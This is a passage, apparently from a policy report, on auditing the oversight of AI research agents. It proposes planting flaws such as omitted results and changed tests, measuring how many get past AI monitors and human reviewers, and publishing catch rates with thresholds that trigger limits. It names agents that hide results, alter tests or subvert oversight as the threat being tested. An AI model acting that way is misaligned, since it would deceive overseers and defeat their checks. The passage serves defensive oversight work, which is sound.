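Concern should fall if approvers catch nearly all planted flaws, including omitted results and changed tests, while still passing most sound work. The evidence would be stronger if outsiders chose the flaws, approvers did not know when they were being tested, and the result held for two generations of agents. It would also be reassuring if approvers made similar and mostly correct decisions whether they saw the agent's report, the opposing report or the raw record.

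Test results should raise concern if approvers refuse flawed projects barely more often than sound ones, or if they catch visible errors but almost no omissions. A catch rate that falls with each new model should also raise concern, especially if the approval rate stays the same and nobody outside the test notices a change.

Pistillo and colleagues propose two figures that companies could report to governments. One is the share of planted flaws that get past both AI monitors and human reviewers. The other is the share of flawed proposals that people overrule when an agent submits them for a decision reserved for humans.

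To measure the whole process, a laboratory has to plant flaws before any AI filters the work. Suppose it plants 100. Its monitors flag 80, another AI passes 40 of those on to people, and the people catch 30. The reviewers have caught 75% of the flaws they saw, but the whole process has caught only 30%. According to Pistillo and colleagues, Anthropic's monitors flag roughly 100,000 records of agent activity a week, and people review about 50 of them, so the filtering could matter more than the reviewers' skill.

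A quarterly report could contain:

- the number of planted flaws and sound control projects, with catch and pass rates for each type of flaw and their margins of error;
- the share of planted flaws that passed the whole process, and the stage at which each one got through;
- approval rates for each version of the readout;
- serious flaws that came to light later, with the level of review they had received and the time to discovery;
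- the models that did the research and wrote the readouts, and who designed the test.

Chan and colleagues rate the feasibility of testing oversight against deliberate subversion as low to moderate, because it needs a safe copy of the company's research environment. They consider overall results less sensitive than details that would reveal specific ways to get past the defences, so a company could publish the overall results and show the details only to a regulator or auditor. They also expect that companies with good results might share them selectively. If a company committed before the first test to publish every quarter, readers would notice a missing result.

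Poor results also need to have consequences. Bodkin and colleagues note that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has proposed thresholds at which its published measures of automation would trigger limits. A laboratory could announce that if the catch rate for serious flaws fell below, say, 80%, its agents could not start large training runs until a repeat test showed an improvement. The laboratory would then have an incentive to plant easy flaws, which is a good reason to let an outsider choose them.
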